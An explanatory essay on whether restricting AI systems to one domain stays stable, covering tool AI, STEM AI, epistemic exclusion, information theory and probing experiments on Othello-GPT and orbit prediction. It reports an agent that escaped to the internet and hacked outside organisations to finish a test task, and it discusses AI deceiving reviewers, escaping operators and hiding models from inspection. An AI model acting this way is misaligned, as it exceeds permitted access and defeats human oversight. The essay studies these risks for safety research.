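# Does restricting an AI system to one domain stay stable as its inputs and uses grow?

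## What it means to restrict an AI system to one domain

A chess program only plays chess, while a large chatbot can discuss chess, write software, explain a contract and suggest what to cook. Some researchers and campaigners propose to make AI safer by keeping each system to one *domain*, meaning one subject, such as chemistry, or one kind of task, such as driving a car or answering a shop's customers. A *domain restriction* is any measure meant to do this. It needs to keep working as the owner gives the system more data, connects it to more tools and uses it for more jobs.

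Domains have no natural boundaries, so someone has to decide where each one ends. Chemistry, for example, overlaps with toxicology and with questions about the price of solvents. Systems also don't divide cleanly into *narrow* ones, competent in one domain, and *general* ones, competent in many. Most fall somewhere between the two. A rough practical sign of narrowness is how much rebuilding a system would need to do another job. Deep Blue, the chess machine of the 1990s, would have to be redesigned to sort mail, while a chatbot would need only a new instruction.

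### How a system comes by its abilities

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Training* is the process of adjusting them. To train a language model, developers have it repeatedly predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting the parameters a little each time to make the right fragment more likely. Grammar, facts and some ability to reason all help with that prediction, so the network acquires them without anyone listing them. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as a few thousand medical questions with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries something without an example to copy, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour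 more likely.

A network that predicts well may contain a *world model*, which is information from which one could work out how its environment will behave. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a world model makes simulation possible, and therefore planning. Safety depends a good deal on what the world model covers. A system with a good model of molecules can plan a synthesis. If it also has a good model of people and computer networks, it has information it could use to plan around its operators.

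With few exceptions, domain-specific models are general models fine-tuned for a particular task, according to RealKM (2025), a knowledge-management publication. Fine-tuning adds to what a network has learned and mostly leaves the rest in place, so a product sold as "a medical AI" or "a legal AI" usually runs on a network that isn't limited to that domain.

### Four places for a restriction

A domain restriction can sit in any of four places, and an everyday example of each may help.

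- A restriction on *knowledge* limits what the system learned. A chess engine contains no medicine because nobody trained it on any.
- A restriction on *inputs* limits what reaches the system while it runs. A spam filter gets the text of incoming mail and has no access to the owner's bank account.
- A restriction on *outputs* limits what the system may say or do. A car's lane-keeping assistant can turn the wheel a few degrees and cannot choose a destination.
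- A restriction on *use* limits what people may do with the system. A hospital might license a program to read chest X-rays on terms that forbid using the results to set insurance premiums.

A developer can restrict an AI system's outputs without restricting its knowledge. An AI agent, for example, is a program that uses a language model and software tools to carry out a task in several steps. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, describes the typical agent as a powerful generalist that developers confine to a small part of its abilities with laboriously written instructions. Those instructions limit only what the agent outputs, and its knowledge stays as broad as before. It is also possible to restrict the knowledge but not the outputs, as when a model that never learned any virology is connected to a search engine that fetches virology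 papers on request.

### Why people expect narrow systems to be safer

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that information absent from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will be absent from its internal state and outputs. Later versions of the argument sometimes drop the condition that the information be absent from both. A system can infer some things it was not given, but only so much, since nobody could deduce an encyclopaedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. Skills are limited in the same way, so a vision system will not turn out to prove theorems. The argument therefore requires restricting both a system's knowledge and its inputs, and the model with the search engine has only the first restriction.

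Drexler made this part of a broader model he called *comprehensive AI services*. Companies were building services such as translation, speech recognition and search, and he argued that enough of these, including services that develop and test new services, would add up to general capability without any general agent. Much of the safety literature of the time instead imagined advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its goals across the world. Each service does a bounded job. A translator, for example, takes in a sentence, returns a translation and is finished, and acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown would not help it do that. Drexler also expected that pressure to run services quickly and cheaply would remove any capacity that did not serve the task.

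A different argument is that a narrow system lacks the breadth to escape its operators' control. To escape and stay out of their control, a system would presumably have to understand computers, people and money, and combine that knowledge in its own plans. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay last revised in March 2025, calls for stopping before artificial general intelligence (AGI) and proposes other things to build instead. Its chapter on those alternatives, *Engineering the future*, locates the danger in systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts this scheme and adds examples. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable but neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor highly capable. A future self-driving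 car that outperformed every human driver would be both autonomous and highly capable. It would still pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could only drive, so the low risk depends entirely on its generality staying low.

In Democracy Now!'s 2026 interview *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, the physicist Max Tegmark similarly contrasts his childhood pocket calculator and programs that translate between English and Japanese with an experimental OpenAI agent. The agent spent four and a half days on a task it was given in a controlled test, broke out onto the open internet and hacked into several outside organisations because that seemed the best way to finish, something a calculator has no means of doing.

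A third argument for restriction is that narrow systems are easier to verify. A stable product built for one purpose lends itself to extensive testing before release, as Drexler notes, because the testers know roughly what it will face. Keep the Future Human goes further and calls for a justified numerical estimate of the probability of failure, as engineers supply in other safety-critical fields, and eventually for mathematical proof that a program has a given property, such as that a human can shut it down. This argument is less settled than the other two. RealKM says only that narrow networks "may" be easier to check, and the experiments on building them, discussed later, bear on the question.

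### Tool AI and the newer proposals

The best-known political form of this idea is the call for *tool AI*, which limits what a system may do and who makes the decisions, but not necessarily what it knows. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) defines tool AI as any AI that stays under human control and helps people reach particular goals, a definition that doesn't mention a domain. He wants governments to allow every tool that meets national safety standards and to withhold approval from AGI until someone can show that it is controllable. *Keep the Future Human* also allows passive "oracles" that are both clever and general, and general systems of human but not superhuman ability, provided that people make the key decisions.

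*Bounded AI might be viable*, which Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, proposes something closer to a true domain restriction. It describes systems with large effects that stay inside a chosen domain, and lists the capabilities they must and must not have. For example, an assistant that searches for drug candidates must understand the literature, browse competently and design laboratory tests. It must not be good at modelling human psychology, or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. But an assistant that browses the internet for chemistry can also read a great deal about psychology and computers. Mateusz partly anticipates this problem by separating the properties of a model from those of the larger system around it, which can widen or narrow the model's abilities and is the part that has effects.

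A more formal version comes from Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. It gives a system three scores between 0 and 1: intelligence *I*, usable knowledge *K*, and control *C*, meaning the actions open to it. Its impact is then

*IKC + KC + C*

where the terms stand for discoveries that intelligence makes possible, for know-how applied by rote, and for sheer access. Control is a factor in every term. With all three scores at 1 the sum is 3. Cut knowledge to 0.1 and it falls to 1.2; cut control to 0.1 instead and it falls to 0.3. On this account a restriction on outputs does more than a restriction on knowledge, though both do something, and limiting intelligence does least.

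The formula is a sketch. Luuk chose its shape to fit a set of axioms, including that control can have large effects even where understanding is shallow, so the formula is not evidence for those axioms. The accompanying simulations add a little evidence. In a fast digital setting, a highly intelligent searcher finished 8.6 times sooner than an ordinary one, and adding ten checkpoints where both had to wait for authorisation cut that ratio to 2.8. But the searchers had no way to bypass the checkpoints, so the simulations leave out the behaviour one would worry about. Luuk's definition of knowledge is still useful. It includes everything the system can read under its starting permissions, wherever the text is stored, so giving a model a search tool widens its knowledge without further training.

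Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not think that controlling AI requires special limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that this takes neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They think control lies mostly with people and organisations.

### What pushes outwards, and what pushes back

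Two pressures could undo a domain restriction. The technical one is that doing a narrow job better may take wider knowledge. Drexler noted that a first-rate translator would need to know about sport, history, human motives and molecular biology, and that developers would have strong incentives to supply all of it. Even in a system made of specialised parts, he expected the part that handles chemistry textbooks to benefit from mathematics, and the best divisions between parts to be soft and drawn for efficiency rather than containment. His answer was that a bounded task does not require bounded knowledge. That may well be right, but it means we can't argue that a system needing broad knowledge will stay in its domain because it lacks other knowledge, so the restriction has to depend on limiting its outputs.

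*LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 language models on clinical questions and found that general-purpose models consistently beat those specialised for medicine. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that medical adaptation improved on the base model by about 17% and 20% in two cases, but Qwen3-8B, a small general model with no medical tuning, had the best average score among the models it compared. In *Medmarks* (2026), a newer general-purpose model scored slightly higher than one medically tuned model on one part of the benchmark (0.559 to 0.552) but lower on open-ended questions (0.413 to 0.476).

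Most medical language models are general models with medical knowledge added. Hardly any of the models compared had only narrow knowledge, so these results don't show that narrow knowledge is inferior. The scores do show why a hospital's supplier might replace a specialised model with next year's general one.

Owners have a commercial incentive to add data and uses to an AI system. One general model can serve every customer, which gives developers enough reason to keep the off-task knowledge that Drexler expected them to remove for efficiency. Mateusz expects the large laboratories to keep developing whichever capabilities are most profitable. Data also attracts further uses. *Keep the Future Human* predicts feeds that generate content for a single person and then return that person's responses to the advertising system. The gradual spread of a system or its data into purposes other than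 the original one is usually called *function creep*, and licence plate readers, discussed later, are a well-documented case.

Others expect specialised tools to win on price. Running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion, according to an estimate in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, and most of an agent's calls to its model are repetitive enough for the smaller one to handle. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) reports a maritime intelligence model that cut an estimated yearly cost from $2.19 million to $8,400 with 75% accuracy, which may not be enough for every ship. More data need not make these models broader, since the first paper suggests logging an agent's calls and using the logs to fine-tune a small specialist for each recurring task.

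Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists will also perform better. Resources are finite, and training on unrelated tasks can make a network worse at each of them, so they think different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry. But their goal is a system that can specialise in anything useful, and they measure it by how fast it learns new skills. This kind of specialisation is meant to improve performance. It is nearly the opposite of a safety restriction, because a system's current specialty confines it less if it can easily switch to another.

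A product can also combine specialist and general models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, joined general language models to specialist medical ones and found that the combination did better on three clinical decision tasks than either kind alone. The combined system is broader than the specialist models within it, though each of those stays as narrow as before.

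### Stability as a test

A restriction is *stable* if it still holds after someone adds data sources, tools or uses, without anyone having to rebuild it each time. To judge whether a real system meets this definition, we need to know what its makers restricted and in which of the four places, what they or others later added, whether the restriction held, and why. A filter that engineers rewrite for every new tool may protect people well, but it isn't stable in this sense, because it works only as long as the engineers keep rewriting it. When an owner deliberately widens a system with all the required permits, no one has bypassed the restriction, but any safety argument that relied on the system being narrow no longer applies.

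Google's translation system, as Drexler described it in 2019, is a simple test case. It could only turn text into text, which is a restriction on outputs. Its developers trained it on tens of millions of sentence pairs and then extended the same design from one language pair to twelve without adding parameters. The restriction held because the form of the task was fixed and training rewarded nothing beyond it, so the extended system still produced only translations. The system's knowledge was not restricted, and Drexler described what the network had absorbed from all that text as "of limited kinds yet indefinite scope".

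## A proposal for an AI that knows science but not people

Google restricted its translation system's outputs but not its knowledge. One proposal for advanced AI does roughly the reverse by keeping a subject out of the system's knowledge. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls it *STEM AI* (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in those fields. They would also use *transparency tools*, which inspect a network's internal computations, to check that it isn't processing information about anything else.

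STEM AI would be much broader than AlphaFold or a chess program, since one system might handle proteins, bridges and number theory. But it would have no detailed model of human beings. Its makers would restrict both its knowledge and its inputs, as Drexler's argument about absent information requires, and would rely on inspection to catch failures.

### Why leave people out

To deceive someone well, you need some idea of what they will believe and what they will forget to check. Hubinger thinks a system with no complex models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick its operators. He takes the idea from an essay by two other safety researchers.

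In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine using an advanced AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The operators first try it on made-up city data, and the designs look good and come with sensible metrics and arguments. If the AI has no model of people, this is decent evidence that the designs are good, because the AI could not have aimed to make them merely look good. If it does model what people approve of, it may have found a design that reviewers like but that serves passengers badly. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material. The student's score still reflects some knowledge of the subject, but less and less as the score rises.

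Keeping knowledge of people out of the system reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When reviewers reject a flawed design, the developers fix the system and try again, and over many rounds this selects for systems whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers directly.

They also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. A small design error could turn a system with an accurate model of people into one that uses the model to manipulate them. A bug could also reverse the sign of the objective, so that the system minimises what it should maximise, which would be less harmful if the objective concerned puzzles rather than human welfare. They add that modelling people might produce agent-like parts inside the system, though they expect this to raise the risk only slightly.

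Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human writing and video. By that standard, a language model fine-tuned on physics would not count as STEM AI, because it was first trained on human writing.

### Hubinger's verdict

Hubinger judges all 11 proposals on four criteria. *Outer alignment* is whether we would like a model that pursued the training objective. *Inner alignment* is whether training produces a model that does pursue it. *Training competitiveness* is whether a developer ahead of its rivals could use the method without losing its lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

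STEM AI probably fails on outer alignment. Hubinger expects that the best possible solver of science problems would have goals that bring it into conflict with people, because things like resources and freedom from interference help with almost any task. The proposal could still work if training never produces such a solver, and he thinks leaving out human models could make that significantly easier to ensure.

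Limiting the model's reasoning to science is not quite enough for inner alignment, though. The model could still create a second model as part of a solution, and the second model's reasoning might not be limited to science. Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from doing any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or they could make sure that any such search is *myopic*, meaning that it picks an output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's later consequences. He says it is somewhat unclear which is the right choice. Both depend on transparency tools that can show what a network is doing.

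His answer on training depends on how hard science turns out to be for machine learning compared with language or robotics. He regards performance as one of the biggest obstacles to the proposal, because STEM AI could not do the many jobs that require understanding people. But he thinks purely scientific work, such as protein folding or nanotechnology, could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could help cure major illnesses.

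Hubinger's most specific criticism is that STEM AI can't help to align other AI systems, which he says every other proposal on his list could do. Aligning an AI requires thinking about people, and STEM AI is supposed to be safe because it doesn't do that. It might therefore speed up the development of dangerous AI without making that AI any more likely to be aligned. Using it for research such as whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software, might help, but he is unsure that this is feasible or would do much good.

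He also lists a second way to keep a system narrow, which he calls *narrow reward modeling*. Developers use human feedback to train an agent for one domain, and also train it to halt when a situation differs too much from those in training. If the halt works, a new data source or a new use may stop the agent until someone retrains it. That could be quite safe, but the restriction isn't stable if every extension requires retraining.

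### Earlier plans

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed a way to control what a very capable AI system knows. He assumed that AI systems can improve other AI systems, that nobody can read what they contain, and that commercial pressure ensures people use them anyway. His first step is to have such a system build the smallest program that can still learn. (MDL stands for *minimum description length*, a measure of a program's size.) Facts take up space, so the smallest learner would contain few of them. It would resemble an infant, who can learn any language but is born knowing no words.

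Teachers would then give copies of this learner measured and audited amounts of information, a process Drexler calls *knowledge metering*. They might teach one copy to be superhuman at designing hypersonic aircraft while withholding anything that states or implies facts about language, politics or geophysics. A second round of shrinking could remove that copy's ability to learn more.

The tasks may still reveal things about the outside world. Drexler proposes starting every task from the same saved copy of the system, so that it keeps nothing from earlier tasks. This would prevent knowledge from accumulating across tasks, however many the owner added. But a single task with enough information in it would still widen what the system knew while it worked on that task.

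Drexler also considered how people would talk to a system that knows nothing about them. In his design, a separate program chats and exchanges sketches with the user, and another turns the request into a formal physical description. The engineering specialists receive only that description. Drexler acknowledges that someone could combine such specialists into a system with no effective limits. He also warns that when the training material includes samples of everyday knowledge, how much a system can infer from them "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

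The closest forerunner of STEM AI is the *behaviorist genie*, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI alignment at the same institute as Hubinger. A *genie* here is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for a user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the explanatory wiki Arbital, describes one that can understand objects and technology very well but may model minds only in ways its makers have approved. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided discussing what happens inside the mind. Yudkowsky hoped the restriction would prevent the AI from manipulating its programmers and from simulating people in such detail that the simulations could suffer.

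To build an AI that knows science but not people, developers would need a reliable way to tell whenever it was modelling a human or anything humans partly affect. The second category includes a lot of science, such as carbon dioxide levels and the results of drug trials. Alternatively, human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI thinks about it. Yudkowsky saw that this would take constant vigilance, and that an AI proposing a new subject every second would give the monitors a lot to check.

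In a comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the idea deserved much attention. He said he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also thought that if an AI was under control only until it began to think about people, something was deeply wrong with it and would cause trouble one way or another. That second objection is a good reason not to rely on ignorance alone. But it doesn't address Kumar and Garrabrant's point about audits, because a reviewer can learn more from a design that looks good if the designer could not have been aiming for the reviewer's approval.

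### The objection that facts are linked

All these plans assume that developers can remove one subject and leave the rest intact. Yudkowsky's own genie depends on this assumption, but his *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) raises the main objection to it, which is that most facts are connected to many others. An *epistemic exclusion* is a limit that keeps an AI from modelling some part of reality, or lets it use only a restricted kind of model there.

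Yudkowsky's example is an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except what is inside your basement, which it has no knowledge of and does not try to learn about. But things in the basement affect things outside it. A freezer there raises the electricity bill, and a workshop makes noise the neighbours hear. An AI rewarded for predicting the bill and the noise would do better with an internal variable that tracks the freezer and the workshop. Its makers might have blocked anything labelled as a model of the basement, but this variable would still model the basement without that label.

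He finds the same problem in arithmetic. Suppose we want an excellent mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. A number is divisible by 9 if its digits add up to a multiple of 9. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so it isn't prime. We would have to make the mathematician ignore this rule whenever it saw 333. But it might also multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), get 333, and learn that way that 333 isn't prime. Each exception we add removes a piece of ordinary arithmetic, so the mathematician soon stops being excellent.

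Yudkowsky then concedes that in practice there is usually a particular reason for an exclusion, and a partial exclusion may be enough for that purpose. We may not need both complete ignorance of the excluded subject and the best possible predictions about everything else. STEM AI, for example, could learn that humans exist and breathe oxygen without becoming able to manipulate anyone. The 333 example is harder than most because one small fact defeats the whole exclusion, whereas skilled manipulation presumably takes a lot of knowledge about people.

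### How accuracy rewards breadth

Information theory makes part of the objection exact. Let *Y* be what a system has to predict, *X* the input it already has, and *Z* a possible new input. *Entropy*, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the possible values of *Y* have probabilities *p(y)*, then

*H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)*

and *H(Y|X)* is the average uncertainty left about *Y* once we know *X*. For any *Y*, *X* and *Z*,

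*H(Y|X, Z) ≤ H(Y|X)*

In words, an additional input never increases the average uncertainty, because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless input. The difference between the two sides is the *conditional mutual information*, *I(Y;Z|X)*, which measures how much *Z* reduces our uncertainty about *Y*, on average, once we know *X*. It is zero only if *Z* doesn't help predict *Y* beyond what *X* provides.

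In this example, which uses invented numbers, a program forecasts whether electricity demand will be high tomorrow. Demand is high on half of all days, so without any inputs the uncertainty is 1 bit. Half of all days are cold, and demand is high on 80% of cold days and 20% of mild ones. An 80% chance leaves an uncertainty of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, and so does a 20% chance. A weather forecast therefore reduces the average uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.72.

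Next the owner adds a calendar. In both kinds of weather, one day in three is a weekend or holiday. The probability of high demand is now 95% on cold working days, 50% on cold days off, 25% on mild working days and 10% on mild days off. The average uncertainty falls to 0.61 bits. Finally the owner adds data on people's movements, which in this example help only on cold days off. On half of those days many people leave town and the chance of high demand is 20%. On the other half they stay at home and the chance is 80%. The uncertainty on cold days off falls from 1 bit to 0.72, but they make up only a sixth of all days, so the average uncertainty falls by about 0.05 bits.

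| Inputs | Average uncertainty left (bits) | Gain from the newest input (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | – |
| Weather | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Weather and calendar | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Weather, calendar and movements | 0.56 | 0.05 |

The rule holds only on average. On a cold day off, the calendar makes the forecaster less certain, since the chance of high demand goes from 80% to 50%. Gains also needn't shrink as inputs accumulate. If *Y* is whether two fair coins match, seeing one coin doesn't help us predict *Y*, but seeing both lets us predict it with certainty. So an owner can't establish that a subject is irrelevant by testing that subject by itself.

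Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) found something similar in France in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*. They studied the winter of 2022–23, when an energy crisis and a government savings campaign left demand 10.6% below what temperature and season predicted. When they added indices of where people were, derived from mobile phone network traffic, to their forecasting models, the typical error of the best forecast fell from 1.4 to 1.16 gigawatts and its average percentage error from 1.8% to 1.6%.

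The most useful of these indices measured how many people were at work. It came second to temperature and ahead of the time of year in a ranking that favours inputs with high mutual information with demand and little overlap with each other. The indices for tourism and residents had no significant effect on national demand. The forecasters therefore had a reason to add only some data about human behaviour to improve accuracy, and a count of people at work is very different from a psychological model that could help someone deceive people.

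### What an actual system would learn

The inequality means that a new input can't make an ideal predictor worse, if that predictor has perfect knowledge of the probabilities and unlimited computing power. This is much weaker than claiming that a trained network will learn everything the input contains.

Information can be present and still be useless in practice. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. They contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but a reader with realistic computing power can use almost none of it. The paper therefore measures information relative to a permitted set of predictors. The usable information in *X* about *Y* is the amount by which *X* lowers the best average error that any predictor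 in the set can achieve. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version, which is more relevant to a real forecaster because it measures what a limited predictor can get from a new input beyond the inputs it already has.

Usable information is never negative, even for a limited predictor, as long as the predictor can ignore an input. Neural networks often can, by setting the relevant weights to zero. But they have to learn which inputs to ignore from a finite number of examples, and a flexible network may instead fit coincidences in its training data that don't hold in new cases. In the theorem of Xu and colleagues, the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. All else equal, measuring the 0.05-bit gain from movements with the same relative precision as the 0.28-bit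 gain from weather could therefore take more than thirty times as much data. The owner also has to pay for the data, and a network of limited size may do better if it uses its capacity for something else.

Limited computing power can also have the opposite effect when the owner withholds *Z* and the system can only guess at it from traces in *X*, as with the basement. Working out a stand-in for *Z* would give an ideal predictor no new information, because anything it computes from *X* was already in *X*. But it might help a limited predictor a lot, just as decrypting a message helps a reader. The inequality therefore explains why owners add inputs, while Yudkowsky's stand-in depends on the system being limited and the excluded subject leaving traces in its inputs.

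Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Patterns appear that move and interact in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules, but a limited one does better by learning about the different kinds of pattern, even though these aren't part of the rules. By analogy, a limited system that studies data produced by people might find a concept of people useful even if nobody supplied one. Researchers have used board games and planetary orbits to test what trained predictors learn.

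Whether a STEM AI stays ignorant of people depends largely on how much its problems reveal about them. If the task is to predict a compound's boiling point from its structure, knowing about human motives should not improve accuracy, so the system should have no reason to learn about them. Kumar and Garrabrant warn, however, that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Someone who sets a physics exam may choose numbers that give a neat answer, and a system trained to match the answer key could benefit from learning that habit. If its developers instead scored it against measurements or computer-checked proofs, examiners' habits would matter less, although people would still have chosen the problems. Transit planning is much harder to separate from people because it has to account for how passengers behave.

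## What predictors of board games and orbits learned

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To tell whether a move is legal, you need to know the current colours, and one move can change many of them. A written record of a game gives only the squares played, but anyone who knows the rules can work out the colours from it. Researchers can therefore check whether a network trained on such records learns about the board without being shown it.

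Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue records of Othello games with a legal move. It had the design of a language model, but its vocabulary was 60 "words", one for each square that players can fill (four discs occupy the other squares from the start). The training data contained no rules, no picture of a board, and no indication that C4 is next to B4. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), one of several recent papers on this network, reports that it has 25.3 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model.

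The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens at C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That copy made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen.

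### Finding the board inside the network

A network turns its input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small, separate program that researchers train to read some fact from those activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to identify whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, only takes weighted sums of the activations, and it got at least 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

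However, an accurate probe doesn't prove that the network encodes the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its account of the experiment that a probe capable of some computation might be working out the board itself. Even if the network does encode the board, it might not use it.

Li and colleagues edited the network's internal encoding of the board. They gave the network part of a game, picked one square, and adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different colour there. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network used its encoded board to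 choose moves, since changing the encoding changed the moves in the right way even in impossible positions.

The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers labelled the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white. Editing also became simpler, because adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations was enough to flip a disc, leaving 0.10 errors on average. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version.

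Developers of STEM AI would inspect a network to check that it has no model of people. But an inspector who searched Othello-GPT with linear probes for black and white discs could have concluded that it had no good model of the board, when the information was there in a form the inspector hadn't thought to look for. A failed search for a model of people would be similarly weak evidence that a network has none.

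Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Trained on all the random games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers aligned the models' internal representations and found them highly similar, which suggests that the game influenced what the models learned more than their designs did. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2%.

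The same experiment offers some evidence that wider knowledge doesn't always help. After training on only 2,000 random games, a GPT-2 model that had already been trained on language made illegal predictions 74.4% of the time, compared with 49.2% for a copy without language training. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, though Mistral did better with language training. The difference disappeared when the models were trained on enough games.

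Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 140,000 games people played in championships. They measured how much each square's encoded state affected the network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. In the one trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because experts consider the whole board. Both networks learned from games with the same rules and data format, but the human games came from people trying to win, and the network learned something about how they play. This is far from understanding human motives, but it is a small example of the leak that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

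### How much of the board it learned

The network doesn't always compute the whole board before predicting a move. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could first read every square correctly. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be good enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the shortcut and the board.

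Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether such a network would also rely on the board when it learned a new task. Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, examines how a network generalises from a few examples. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, a network that relies on the board should give both the same answer on any new task that depends only on the board.

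For each of 100 datasets, the researchers assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board at random, fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 examples, and recorded its answers for other move sequences. They scored the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, although its predicted moves were legal 99.9% of the time. It was especially likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the correct one.

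An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same two measures, so learning Othello hadn't given the network a general tendency to rely on the board. But training did help when the new task was to say which colour held more squares. The trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, and the untrained one 75.4%.

These results don't contradict the editing experiments, which tested the task the network was trained for. A network can use a board to choose moves without relying on that board when it learns a new task. Training for legal moves rewards only the features that affect which moves are legal, and the network seems to have learned mostly those.

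### Orbits without gravity

The other main experiment by Vafa and colleagues used planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets follow ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*

where *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, such as tides. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits had learned anything like it.

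A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' next positions from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The data contained 20 billion tokens, the small units in which a transformer reads its input. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stayed still.

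The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They repeated the test on 10,000 simulated solar systems and used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law the network's answers followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m₁*)), which doesn't depend on distance.

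The examples contained enough information to recover Newton's law. When the researchers gave a very simple method the same examples along with the true masses, positions and velocities, its answers led to the law in all five samples. They also considered whether the solar systems were poor training data because each sun was so much heavier than its planets. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was again wrong.

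Three general language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly did badly on a similar test, although their training text included plenty of physics. For each solar system, the researchers gave them positions and ten force values without saying that the values were forces. The trial covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released much stronger models.

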